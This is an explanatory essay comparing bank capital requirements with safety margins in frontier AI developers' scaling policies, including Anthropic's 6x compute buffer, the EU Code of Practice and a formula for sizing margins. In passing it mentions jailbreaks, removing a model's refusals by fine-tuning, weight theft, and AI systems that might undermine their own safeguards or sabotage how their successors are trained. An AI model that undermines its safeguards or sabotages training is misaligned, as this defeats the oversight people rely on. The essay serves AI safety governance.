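# Safety margins in frontier AI scaling policies and how to keep them under competition

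## Bank capital rules and frontier AI safety policies in outline

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, about a dozen of them have published a scaling policy, which many people in the field call a frontier AI safety framework. It sets out which safeguards a developer must have in place, depending on what its models can do. Deciding when to add the safeguards is the hard part of following such a policy. A developer that waits until its model can plainly help someone build a biological weapon has acted too late, but one that acts long before then loses time and revenue while its rivals carry on. A safety margin is the distance a developer deliberately keeps between the point where it must act and the point where the risk becomes unacceptable.

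Bank supervisors have worked on a similar problem for decades. They want every bank to keep a margin of safety against failure. A bank would usually keep a smaller margin than they want because it bears only part of the losses from its own failure, and competition gives it a reason to shrink the margin further. Supervisors therefore impose layers of capital requirements, some fixed and some that vary with the economy. Whether any of this applies to AI is an open question, and answering it requires knowing how bank capital rules and frontier AI safety policies work.

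### What bank capital is

A bank funds its loans with two kinds of money. Most of it is debt, chiefly deposits and bonds, which the bank has to pay back. The rest is capital, which belongs to the bank's owners. For example, a bank might have 100 of loans, funded by 92 of deposits and 8 of capital. If borrowers default on 5, the bank still has 95 of loans against the 92 it owes, so the owners lose 5 of their 8 and the depositors lose nothing. If borrowers default on 10, the capital is gone and the depositors are 2 short.

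Losses fall on capital first because shareholders own only what remains after the bank has paid everyone else. Steven Kelly of the Yale Program on Financial Stability told the trade publication Banking Dive that this order is preferable because stockholders' losses do far less economic damage than depositors' losses, which people would call a crisis. The Bank of England's *What is capital?* explains that a bank raises capital by retaining profits or selling new shares. The bank can lend this money like any other, so it doesn't have to hold capital as cash in a safe.

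Supervisors have to make banks hold capital because much of the cost of a bank failure falls on people outside the bank. In 2008 the British government bailed out several banks, and the country went into its deepest recession for 80 years. *Understanding the EU banking sector's capital framework*, a note for the European Central Bank (Dzezulskis, Libertucci and McPhilemy, 2026), describes the aim as making banks hold more capital than they would choose, so that shareholders can absorb unexpected losses in all but very unlikely scenarios.

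How much capital a bank needs depends on what it has lent and to whom. A mortgage on a modest house and a loan to a struggling airline carry different risks, so supervisors count each asset in proportion to its estimated riskiness and call the total risk-weighted assets. With a weight of 50%, 200 of loans count as 100. Some banks take their weights from the rulebook. Others, with their supervisor's permission, estimate them with their own models, which gives them an interest in low estimates. The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes the international standard, therefore set a floor. Under its *Risk-based capital requirements*, a bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of the figure that the rulebook's weights would give. In the standard's worked example, a bank whose preferred methods give 76, where the rulebook's weights give 140, has to use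 101.5.

Risk-weighted assets are an imprecise measure of risk. Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues (2026), in *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks*, collected figures for 29 of the world's largest banks. At the end of 2025, risk-weighted assets were about 26% of total assets at the British banks in the sample and about 55% at the Chinese ones. The gap may partly reflect real differences in risk, but they think it partly comes from how conservatively each country measures risk. Basel III also includes a leverage ratio, which compares capital with exposures that are not weighted by risk, as a backstop in case the weights are wrong.

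### The Basel III layers

Basel III is the version of the standard that the Committee drew up after the financial crisis of 2007–09. Its main measure is the CET1 ratio, which is a bank's highest-quality capital (common equity tier 1, mostly common shares and retained profits) as a share of its risk-weighted assets. The required ratio is made up of layers.

- The minimum requirement is 4.5%, and a bank must meet it at all times. Supervisors treat a bank that falls below its minimum as no longer viable and hand it to the authority that deals with failed banks.
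- The capital conservation buffer is another 2.5%. Every bank should hold it in normal times and may draw on it when it makes losses, at the price of limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.
- The countercyclical buffer is a further 0 to 2.5%. A national authority raises it while excessive lending builds up risk across the whole system, and lowers it when stress arrives.
- A surcharge of 1 to 3.5% applies to the largest banks, those whose failure would do most damage to everyone else. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, publishes the list every year. It goes by size, links to other banks, complexity, cross-border business and how hard the bank would be to replace.

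The 4.5% is a strict minimum requirement, and a firm that falls below it is no longer free to carry on as before. Everything else in the list is a regulatory buffer, which a firm may use under stress if it accepts the restrictions.

Suppose a bank has 100 of risk-weighted assets and 12 of CET1. Its national authority has set the countercyclical buffer at 1%, and the bank is on the list of the largest banks, with a surcharge of 1%. Its requirement is 4.5 + 2.5 + 1 + 1 = 9. The remaining 3 is its management buffer, the amount a firm chooses to keep above everything its supervisor requires. Behn, Rancoita and Rodriguez d'Acri (2020), in *Macroprudential capital buffers*, found that euro area banks keep sizeable management buffers.

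If the bank loses 3 and its risk-weighted assets stay at 100, it still meets every requirement. If it loses 5 instead, its capital falls to 7, which is inside its regulatory buffers, so it must limit what it pays out but can keep lending. Only a loss of more than 7.5 takes it below the minimum. The ratio can also fall without a loss. If the bank lends more until its risk-weighted assets reach 133, its original capital of 12 gives a ratio of 9%, which leaves no management buffer.

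The example leaves out two complications. First, Basel III also has minimums of 6% and 8% for wider definitions of capital, which the bank here meets with other instruments such as long-term subordinated debt. If it had only its 12 of CET1, it would need 8 to meet those minimums, and the remaining 4 would leave it half a percentage point short of its buffers. Second, supervisors can impose extra requirements on individual banks for risks that the standard calculation misses. Including these, Baudino and colleagues estimate that the average binding CET1 requirement for the largest banks ranges from 8% in Canada to a little over 11% in the United Kingdom, so the example's total of 9% is realistic.

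Supervisors also do not regard the capital layers as finished. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026), the committee responsible for the British financial system set a goal of having a single buffer that it could release in times of stress and that banks could use without automatic limits on payouts.

### What a scaling policy is

A scaling policy is built around threat models rather than a ratio. A threat model is a detailed account of how an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe, and the most common ones concern biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. The developer derives a capability threshold from each threat model. This is a level of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. The developer then runs evaluations, which test how close a model has come to the threshold. Testers have to try hard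 to bring out the model's full abilities, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards: filters against misuse, limits on who gets access, monitoring, and security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

The developer still has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, treats this as a separate threshold. A model that has crossed the capability threshold may be deployed or trained further only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

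An if-then commitment joins these parts: if a model can do X, the developer will have safeguard Y in place before it takes step Z. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, quotes an example from OpenAI's policy. If a model can give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it deploys the model. If a model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, the safeguards must be in place during development too. This form is attractive because a developer can commit before the danger exists, without paying for safeguards that nobody needs yet.

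The commitments have had some effect. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all applied stronger safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

The thresholds are less precise than banks' 4.5% minimum, though, because the developer judges what counts as "meaningful" help or "sufficiently" minimised risk. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that the science is young and needs flexibility. xAI and the coding start-up Magic rely more on quantitative test scores.

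### Who has one, and who must

Anthropic published the first scaling policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, an AI governance research institute. METR's list from December 2025 also has twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The list includes no Chinese developers.

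All twelve policies describe safeguards for deployed models, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in only nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. By METR's count, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds, so their policies specify no capability level that would trigger a commitment. The policies also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

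Frontier AI safety policies began as voluntary promises, and in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described most AI risk management as voluntary. A few jurisdictions have since turned parts of it into law or are doing so.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, gives the details. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The Code also calls for safety margins.

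California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer, Jon Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that cover safety frameworks. California may go further. In November 2026 the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*.

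A developer in California must publish thresholds and keep to its framework, but it chooses the thresholds itself. A roughly equivalent banking rule would require each bank to announce its own minimum capital ratio and obey it, without the 4.5% minimum that regulators set for all banks.

### Competitive stress

For a bank, stress means losses. An AI developer faces competitive stress, a period in which it expects to lose its position if it takes longer over safety than its rivals. That expectation is enough to count as stress, even if nothing has gone wrong yet and the developer's accounts show no sign of it.

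Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is unusually open about how competition limits what the company will promise. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. The company wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

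Competitive pressure can also affect the baseline against which a developer measures its model's risk. The developer can use a fixed historical standard, or it can consider only the risk the model adds to what already exists. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed standard could hold a developer back when others proceed with weaker safeguards, while a baseline that moves with existing risk lets acceptable risk rise gradually.

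The Basel Committee wants banks to use their buffers when losses come, but says they should not run them down in normal times "simply to compete with other banks and win market share". Supervisors may put a time limit on a bank that does. Competition is the one reason for thinning a margin that the Committee expressly rejects, and it is also the reason an AI developer is most likely to have.

The table below pairs each layer of bank capital with its nearest counterpart in AI. This comparison has not yet been tested. A bank's loss reduces its capital by the same amount, but a model's new abilities cannot be subtracted from the strength of its safeguards because the two have no common unit. The AI counterpart to the countercyclical buffer is so far only an idea.

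| Banking layer | Size (% of risk-weighted assets) | Nearest AI counterpart (still to be tested) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirement | 4.5 | Safeguards a developer must have once a model reaches a capability threshold, failing which it halts |
| Capital conservation buffer | 2.5 | Safety margin between the point where the developer must act and the point where risk becomes unacceptable |
| Countercyclical buffer | 0 to 2.5 | A margin that an authority would widen while risk builds up across the industry |
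| Surcharge for the largest banks | 1 to 3.5 | Extra legal duties for large frontier developers or the most capable models |
| Management buffer | The bank's choice (3 in the example) | Safeguards that a developer adds earlier, or makes stronger, than its policy or the law requires |

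## What counts as a safety margin in an AI scaling policy

A safety margin is the gap between two levels of capability. The higher level is the danger point, where the risk from a model becomes unacceptable, given the safeguards around it. The lower level is the action point, where the scaling policy requires the developer to add safeguards, restrict access or stop training. The gap counts as a margin only if the developer keeps it deliberately. A company whose current model is far below the danger point still has no margin if its policy would let a later model reach that point before requiring action.

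A hypothetical example shows what the margin is for. Suppose testers could score a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon from 0 to 100. With the developer's current safeguards, the risk becomes unacceptable at 80, and its policy requires it to act at 60, so the margin is 20. A new model scores 58 and the developer carries on. But the testers missed some of what the model can do, and its real level is 63. More training before the next test raises it to 69. After release, users find better ways to prompt it and connect it to other software, which raises it to 73. The misuse filter is also weaker than the developer believed, so the danger point is really 75. After all four problems, the model is still 2 points below the danger point. If the policy had let the developer wait until 80, a model that scored 78 could have reached 93 in the same way.

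### Thresholds, safeguards and safety factors

A capability threshold can sit at either end of the safety margin. Google DeepMind puts its thresholds at the dangerous end and sets an alert below them. Another developer could publish a threshold low enough to act on directly. Readers can't tell the size of a margin from the threshold alone, because two developers could publish the same threshold for biological weapons and keep very different margins if one acts on the first warning sign and the other waits for proof.

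Safeguards raise the danger point, which is different from keeping a distance below it. If the developer in the example builds a better filter, the danger point might rise from 80 to 90. If the developer then waits until 80 before acting again, its margin shrinks from 20 to 10, even though its safeguards are stronger.

An engineer's safety factor is the load that breaks a structure divided by the load it is meant to carry. A cable that snaps at 10 tonnes and carries 2 has a factor of 5. Engineers learn the breaking load by breaking cables, but nobody can locate a model's danger point by causing the catastrophe. Unlike a cable, a misuse filter also has to withstand people who search for its weaknesses. And while a cable's load may stay the same for its whole life, developers expect each new model to be more capable than the last, so much of the value of an AI safety margin is the time it gives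 them to prepare the next safeguards.

### What the margin has to cover

Tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than at showing that it can't. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its scaling policy, conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do. One reason tests underestimate a model is that harmlessness training makes it refuse dangerous requests it could have fulfilled, and the tester records a failure. Developers correct for such underestimates by testing versions without the refusal training and by giving testers the tools an attacker would have. The 2023 policy also built an allowance into its threshold by counting a model as dangerous if extra work costing less than 1% of its training cost would bring out the dangerous ability.

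Some of the gap remains whatever testers do because, as Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains, outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the developer put into assessing them. The company makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does.

Models also improve between tests. Developers train them in large steps, a serious evaluation can take about a month, and training may continue in the meantime. A developer can therefore choose between testing often and keeping a wide margin. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, suggests light tests at each doubling of effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) and further tests at other moments, such as before the model gets new tools or more teams gain access to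 it. Testing more often reduces the growth between tests but can make under-elicitation worse. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it reported that testing every three months had led its teams to prioritize frequency over thoroughness and better methods.

After a model's release, people keep finding ways to get more out of it, through better prompts, software that lets it work as an agent, or further training on specialised data. The 2024 revision of Anthropic's scaling policy required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely accessible techniques such as these advanced surprisingly fast. The company said it included "headroom" in case someone stole the model or customised it in the months after testing. Because it had no metric for these gains, it measured them by time, and six months' worth of accumulated improvements triggered a full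 reassessment.

Finally, safeguards can fail. Users get round filters with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering. Someone who has the weights can train the model not to refuse, and Anthropic judged in 2023 that this would almost certainly cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A capable enough model might also undermine the safeguards itself. Theft can remove several safeguards at once, because a thief running a stolen copy faces no filter, monitoring or access limits. The danger point then falls to where it would be for an unprotected model.

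These four problems don't offset one another, because each leaves the model closer to the danger point than the developer believes. They can also all occur together, as they did in the example.

### Anthropic's 6x buffer

In its September 2023 scaling policy, Anthropic designed its tests to trigger at "slightly lower capability levels than those we are concerned about" and aimed for a buffer of 6x in effective compute. It defined effective compute as roughly the computation a model would have needed without any improvement in training techniques. It promised to test after every 4x increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. The buffer was larger than the 4x interval so that training could safely continue during an evaluation.

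The policy also set out what would happen when a test triggered:

- If the safeguards for the next level were ready, the company would switch them on and continue training.
- If they weren't, it would pause training and work out how dangerous the model really was. A model close to the danger point would stay paused until the safeguards were in place.
- If the test had triggered too early, leaving a buffer of more than 6x, the company would write new tests and update its policy before training resumed.
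- If the model had already passed the danger point, staff would lock down its weights at once and senior managers would decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic could confirm the 6x margin only if it knew where the danger point was, and it was running the tests because it didn't know. Outsiders could check that it tested at every 4x increase, but they couldn't check that a warning test sat 6x below a level of danger that no model had reached.

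Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not "mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer" it should require, though it still called such a figure an aspirational goal. It replaced the figure with two general requirements. Testers had to match the effort of realistic attackers and estimate informally how further training and research would change the results. The company would then make a case that the model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, and its chief executive and a designated officer would decide whether to accept it. If they did not, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

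The explanation seems sound, and because nobody could verify the 6x, dropping it weakened the policy less than it might seem. But the revision also removed a public promise that the margin would be larger than the interval between tests. It kept the 4x interval but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six, so models had more time to improve between tests, with no stated buffer to cover that improvement. Under the old policy, Anthropic would also have stopped offering a model to new customers if it learned that testers had underestimated it. The commentary *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the replacement for that commitment as slightly worse.

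The July 2026 version mentions the buffer only in its changelog. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, and it says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. A margin could form part of such an argument, but Anthropic doesn't explicitly ask for one in the policy. Anthropic also publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's law.

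### The EU Code of Practice

The clearest requirement for a margin is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that deals with the most capable models. Under Measure 4.1, a developer that signs the Code must decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must be appropriate for the risk, and it must allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three things:

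- the sources of risk, for example because capabilities improve after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, for example because testers under-elicited the model or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past;
- the safeguards, which people or models might circumvent, deactivate or subvert.

This covers all four problems above, since growth between tests and improvement after release both count as capability gained after the assessment. Under Measure 4.2, a developer may proceed only if the risk is acceptable with the margin included. If the risk isn't acceptable, or foreseeably soon won't be, the developer must hold back, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

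Measure 7.2 then requires the developer to send a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, before a model goes on the market. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, "including details of the safety margins incorporated", and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding.

None of these measures says how large a margin must be. The Code allows a developer to express its estimate of a risk as a word such as "moderate", so a developer could presumably describe its margin in words too. The sample clause in METR's template follows Measure 4.1 closely and promises only margins that are "appropriate for each systemic risk". It has no figure and no blank for one, although other parts of the template leave blanks for numbers. METR warns that the draft may not fully comply with the Code.

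### Margins at other developers

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI similarly promises to "incorporate appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept a model's remaining risk. The framework gives no number, but it describes two practices that create a margin. OpenAI treats the abilities a model shows in a single round of testing as a lower bound, and it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they were. The document is also the public summary of a fuller framework under the EU Code, so the AI Office may see more detail than the public does.

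Google DeepMind comes closest to describing the margin as a mechanism. Its Critical Capability Levels mark the points where a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets alert thresholds below these levels to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

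Google DeepMind calls the distance between the alert and the critical level its "safety buffer" and can change it in either direction. If progress speeds up so much that the buffer is no longer adequate, the company may test more often or move the alert. If a model sets off an alert but proves to be far from the critical level, and its risks remain acceptable, the company may update the alert threshold instead. A badly placed alert should be moved, but a company under competitive pressure will find it easier to conclude that the alert was wrong than that the model is dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy also allowed such changes, but it required a published update before training could resume. Google DeepMind's framework has no such requirement.

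In April 2026 the company added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for significant risks that appear before the severe ones. These levels give earlier warning in the areas they cover, but each has its own danger point and needs its own margin.

Other developers' policies use methods that could include a safety margin but are not margins in themselves. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, and derives its thresholds from them. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) uses an early screen, in which the company identifies the technical bottlenecks between a model and a given harm and uses them to rule out some scenarios before fuller testing. This screen provides a margin if it clears only models that are well short of overcoming those bottlenecks.

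xAI's 2025 policy had exact numbers. The commentary *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes two of them: a model had to be dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, and had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. The commentary calls these thresholds "near-meaningless", and they show why a number is not enough. A pass mark becomes part of a margin only when someone can say how far it lies from the point of danger, and a model that lies just under half the time under pressure is not obviously far from anything. xAI (2026) has since issued a new framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026.

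### Comparing the margin with bank capital

Bank capital has a common unit and absorbs losses, a bank can rebuild it after use, and a supervisor can check it. Safety margins in AI scaling policies have each of these properties only in a narrower form, so bank capital is not a close model for them.

### A common unit

Capital and losses are both measured in money, and the obvious objection is that AI has no such shared unit. Effective compute is the nearest candidate, but it tracks general progress in training and is a poor measure of any particular danger. Another six-fold increase might barely improve a model's help with pathogens, or it might enable the model to help amateurs complete the one step that had stopped all of them. In 2024 Anthropic still described how to track effective compute as an open research question.

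The banks' unit is partly a construction too, because risk-weighted assets, the denominator of the CET1 ratio, rest on estimates that supervisors themselves don't fully trust. A rough scale can still work if everyone uses the same one. But the numerator is measured in money, and a bank whose risk weights are wrong can at least count what it has lost.

Time may be a better unit than compute. A developer can estimate how many months remain before its models reach the danger point and how long its next safeguards will take to build. If the answers are eight months and six, its margin is two months. The European Commission's text already requires the first estimate, since signatories must forecast when they will have a model above the highest risk tier they have reached so far. A compute buffer can also be converted into time. At the 35-fold yearly growth Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024,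 a 6x buffer lasts about six months. But a margin in months shrinks when progress speeds up, and it doesn't measure how much the testers missed or how much a filter lets through.

### Absorbing losses

An AI safety margin is the distance a developer keeps from the danger point. Unlike bank capital, which covers losses after they happen, the margin can't compensate victims if a model helps someone start an epidemic.

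Some of these harms are also irreversible, which strengthens the objection. Nobody can recall a released pathogen or stolen model weights. Anthropic's 2026 policy lists a less familiar case, in which AI systems commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, for instance by manipulating how their successors are trained. Anthropic observes that such sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible.

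The best reply is that the margin absorbs errors before they cause harm. In the example at the start of this section, the margin of 20 absorbed a poor test, extra training, clever users and a weak filter, and nobody was hurt. Bank capital similarly covers losses beyond those the bank expected. Developers can also still reverse many AI errors when they discover them. If a model in training turns out to be past the danger point, the developer can lock it away or delete it, as Anthropic planned to in 2023, provided the model has not already escaped or done damage inside the company.

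The comparison with banks holds only up to the danger point. When a bank runs out of capital, an authority takes it over and limits the damage, but no authority can take back dangerous model weights after they are released. Supervisors let banks draw on their buffers in bad times partly because the consequences are manageable, and that reasoning gets weaker as the harm gets harder to undo. A margin against AI-assisted fraud could reasonably be thinner than one against a pandemic, and the Code allows for this difference by requiring a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk".

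### Rebuilding after use

A bank that has used some of its capital can raise more, but an AI developer may not be able to restore a safety margin once it is used up, because capability seems only to increase. Each generation of models can do more than the last, and users keep learning to get more out of the existing ones.

A developer can restore a safety margin by strengthening a model's safeguards or by offering a less capable model. The 2024 revision of Anthropic's policy listed quick measures for a model that needed stronger safeguards than it had: blocking some of its responses, switching users to a weaker model in one subject, or making automated monitoring more sensitive. If these weren't enough, the company would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one until the safeguards were ready. The rest of society can also raise the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic noted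 in 2023 that a model might later need fewer safeguards if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved.

This works only while the developer controls the model. It can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't withdraw weights that people have downloaded or stolen. Rebuilding the margin may also take more than money. A bank needs willing investors to rebuild its capital, whereas Anthropic warned that its higher safety levels might require research or technical breakthroughs. Until that work succeeds, a developer that has used up its margin can restore it only by limiting its models or waiting, the options that competitive pressure makes hardest to take.

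### Checking by a supervisor

A bank supervisor can compare a reported CET1 ratio with a required one, but an AI supervisor has no required figure and depends on the developer for most of the evidence. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* likewise concludes that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. On this view, a supervisor can confirm that a report discusses a safety margin but can't tell whether the margin exists.

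A supervisor in the EU has more to work with than that. The European Commission's text entitles the AI Office to the unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation, and to the details of each model's margin. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. But the AI Office may not have enough staff to use all this. When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who had led the drafting said that the office's AI safety unit should grow to 100 staff.

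Developers have also begun to accept outside scrutiny voluntarily. Anthropic now commits to external review of its risk reports in some circumstances. The reviewers see almost everything and publish their disagreements. Anthropic calls this an experiment because such reviews have no established organisations or procedures.

Even without a required figure, a supervisor could test parts of a margin. It could have outside experts repeat a developer's evaluation with more time and better tools. If the model's score rose sharply, the developer's margin for under-elicitation was too small. The supervisor could also use the track record that Measure 4.1 mentions. Signatories already have to forecast when their models will reach the next risk tier, and the supervisor can compare those forecasts with the actual dates. If a developer's models repeatedly reached tiers earlier than forecast, the supervisor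 would have grounds to demand a wider margin, even if the developer considered its present one appropriate.

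## How large a margin should be

A safety margin is large enough if the model is still short of the danger point when the developer has finished responding to a warning. The size needed depends on how fast models improve, how often the developer tests them, how long the developer takes to respond, and how much the tests miss. The rule below illustrates one way to combine these factors, but no developer or regulator has adopted it.

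margin ≥ r(D + L) + e + p

- r is the growth rate of effective compute.
- D is the time between tests.
- L is the time the developer needs, once a test has set off the alarm, to stop or to install stronger safeguards.
- e is an allowance for abilities that the testers failed to bring out.
- p is an allowance for improvements that people find later, such as better prompts and tools.

The rule uses logarithms because effective compute grows by multiplication, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Multiplying the growth factors directly gives the same margin. If a model's effective compute can grow 2x between tests and another 3x while the developer responds, the margin has to be at least 6x.

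Weak safeguards move the danger point itself, so the rule doesn't include them. A developer should account for them by setting the danger point where it would be if attackers got past some of the safeguards.

### Anthropic's 2023 figures

In its first scaling policy, Anthropic aimed for a 6x buffer and promised to test after every 4x increase in effective compute. Suppose for now that e and p are zero, so the tests find everything and nobody improves the model afterwards. In the worst case, a model scores just under the trigger, training continues, and the next test comes after effective compute has grown 4x, which leaves 1.5x of the buffer.

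How long 1.5x lasts depends on the growth rate. Anthropic's July 2026 policy uses an illustrative baseline of 9x a year, made up of 3x more computation and 3x better algorithms. At that rate the developer has about 2.2 months to act, since the logarithm of 1.5 is about 18% of the logarithm of 9. The policy describes a doubled rate of progress as two years of growth in one, or 81x, which would leave the developer about 1.1 months. A margin fixed in compute therefore gives the developer less time as progress speeds up, even though it is still nominally 6x.

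How large the margin should be also depends on the testing schedule. The table shows how many months a 6x buffer leaves for a response in the worst case. The 35x row uses Anthropic's estimate for 2018 to 2024.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Test every 4x | Test every 2x | Test every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | 2.2 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| 35x | 1.4 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 81x | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

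Anthropic's 2023 policy also called for quarterly tests. At 9x a year, a model grows only about 1.7x in three months, so the quarterly test would usually come first, and 2.2 months is a pessimistic figure for the time left. But quarterly tests leave much less time when progress accelerates. Doubling the pace, to 81x a year, cuts the time left from 6.8 months to 1.9, because the model grows more before each test and then uses up the remaining margin faster. Tests tied to compute avoid this problem because they come sooner when growth is faster, but that also makes them harder to carry out. At 81x a year, a test every 2x would be due about every two months, and a serious evaluation can take a month.

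A developer controls L more directly than any other term. If a company is willing to stop training, it can do so within days, and even 1.5x is plenty. If it intends to continue until the next safeguards are ready, L is however long those safeguards take, which could be a year. A credible promise to pause therefore replaces much of the margin a developer would otherwise need. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause, and to keep supplying its partners with existing models in the meantime. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) suggests that companies might also need to prepare their service contracts for a pause.

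### The allowances for what tests miss

In practice, e and p are not zero. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers got better answers from a language model by offering it a $300,000 tip. Few testers would have thought of that, and nobody knows how many such tricks remain undiscovered.

The right margin also depends on how much an attacker can spend. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses a test in which AI agents attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Raising an agent's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A developer that tests at 10 million tokens therefore underestimates what a well-funded attacker could do with the model. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the UK's AI Security Institute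 first reported that 3 out of 10 attempts completed the whole attack, and a more recent evaluation found 6 out of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could be chance, but it could also be that the first evaluation failed to bring out the model's full ability, a problem known as under-elicitation.

Even modest allowances for testers' oversights and later improvements can make a 6x buffer too small. Suppose the oversights are worth 2x in effective compute and the improvements another 1.5x, and the developer tests every three months and needs two more to respond. If effective compute grows 9x a year, it can grow 2.5x in those five months, so the margin has to be about 7.5x. At 81x a year, the margin has to be nearly 19x. Anthropic anticipated some of this in its 2023 policy, which said that more dangerous models might require tests at every 2x increase in effective compute, or a larger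 buffer to allow for advances in post-training and elicitation.

### Stress tests

Supervisors set part of a bank's capital buffer by simulating a severe recession. In its 2026 stress test, the Federal Reserve (2026) estimated that such a recession would cost large American banks more than $708 billion and lower their combined capital ratio by 1.6 percentage points. Each bank's own result helps set its stress capital buffer, which replaces the standard conservation buffer. The Federal Reserve adds this buffer, which is at least 2.5%, to the 4.5% minimum capital ratio.

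The calculation adds a year of planned dividends to the fall in the bank's CET1 ratio during the imagined recession. A bank whose ratio would fall from 12% to 8.5%, and which plans dividends worth 0.5%, needs a buffer of 4%. Adding the 4.5% minimum brings its requirement to 8.5%, before any surcharge for size. If the bank held exactly that much when the recession came, its losses and dividends would bring it down to the minimum.

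An AI developer could size e in a similar way. It would run its ordinary evaluation and then give outside experts several months, a large budget and permission to fine-tune the model. The gap between the two results is an estimate of what the ordinary evaluation misses. The developer could set L by timing a rehearsed response, from the first alarm to the moment the new safeguards work. Like the stress capital buffer, the resulting margin should have a floor, because an easy test or a lucky year would otherwise bring it close to zero.

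Stress test results are unstable even for banks, which have long records of past losses. In 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging its results so that each bank's buffer would change less from year to year. In February 2026 it froze the buffers until 2027, when it can recalculate them with models revised to reflect public comments. An AI stress test would be cruder than the bank tests for a long time.

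### Costs and benefits

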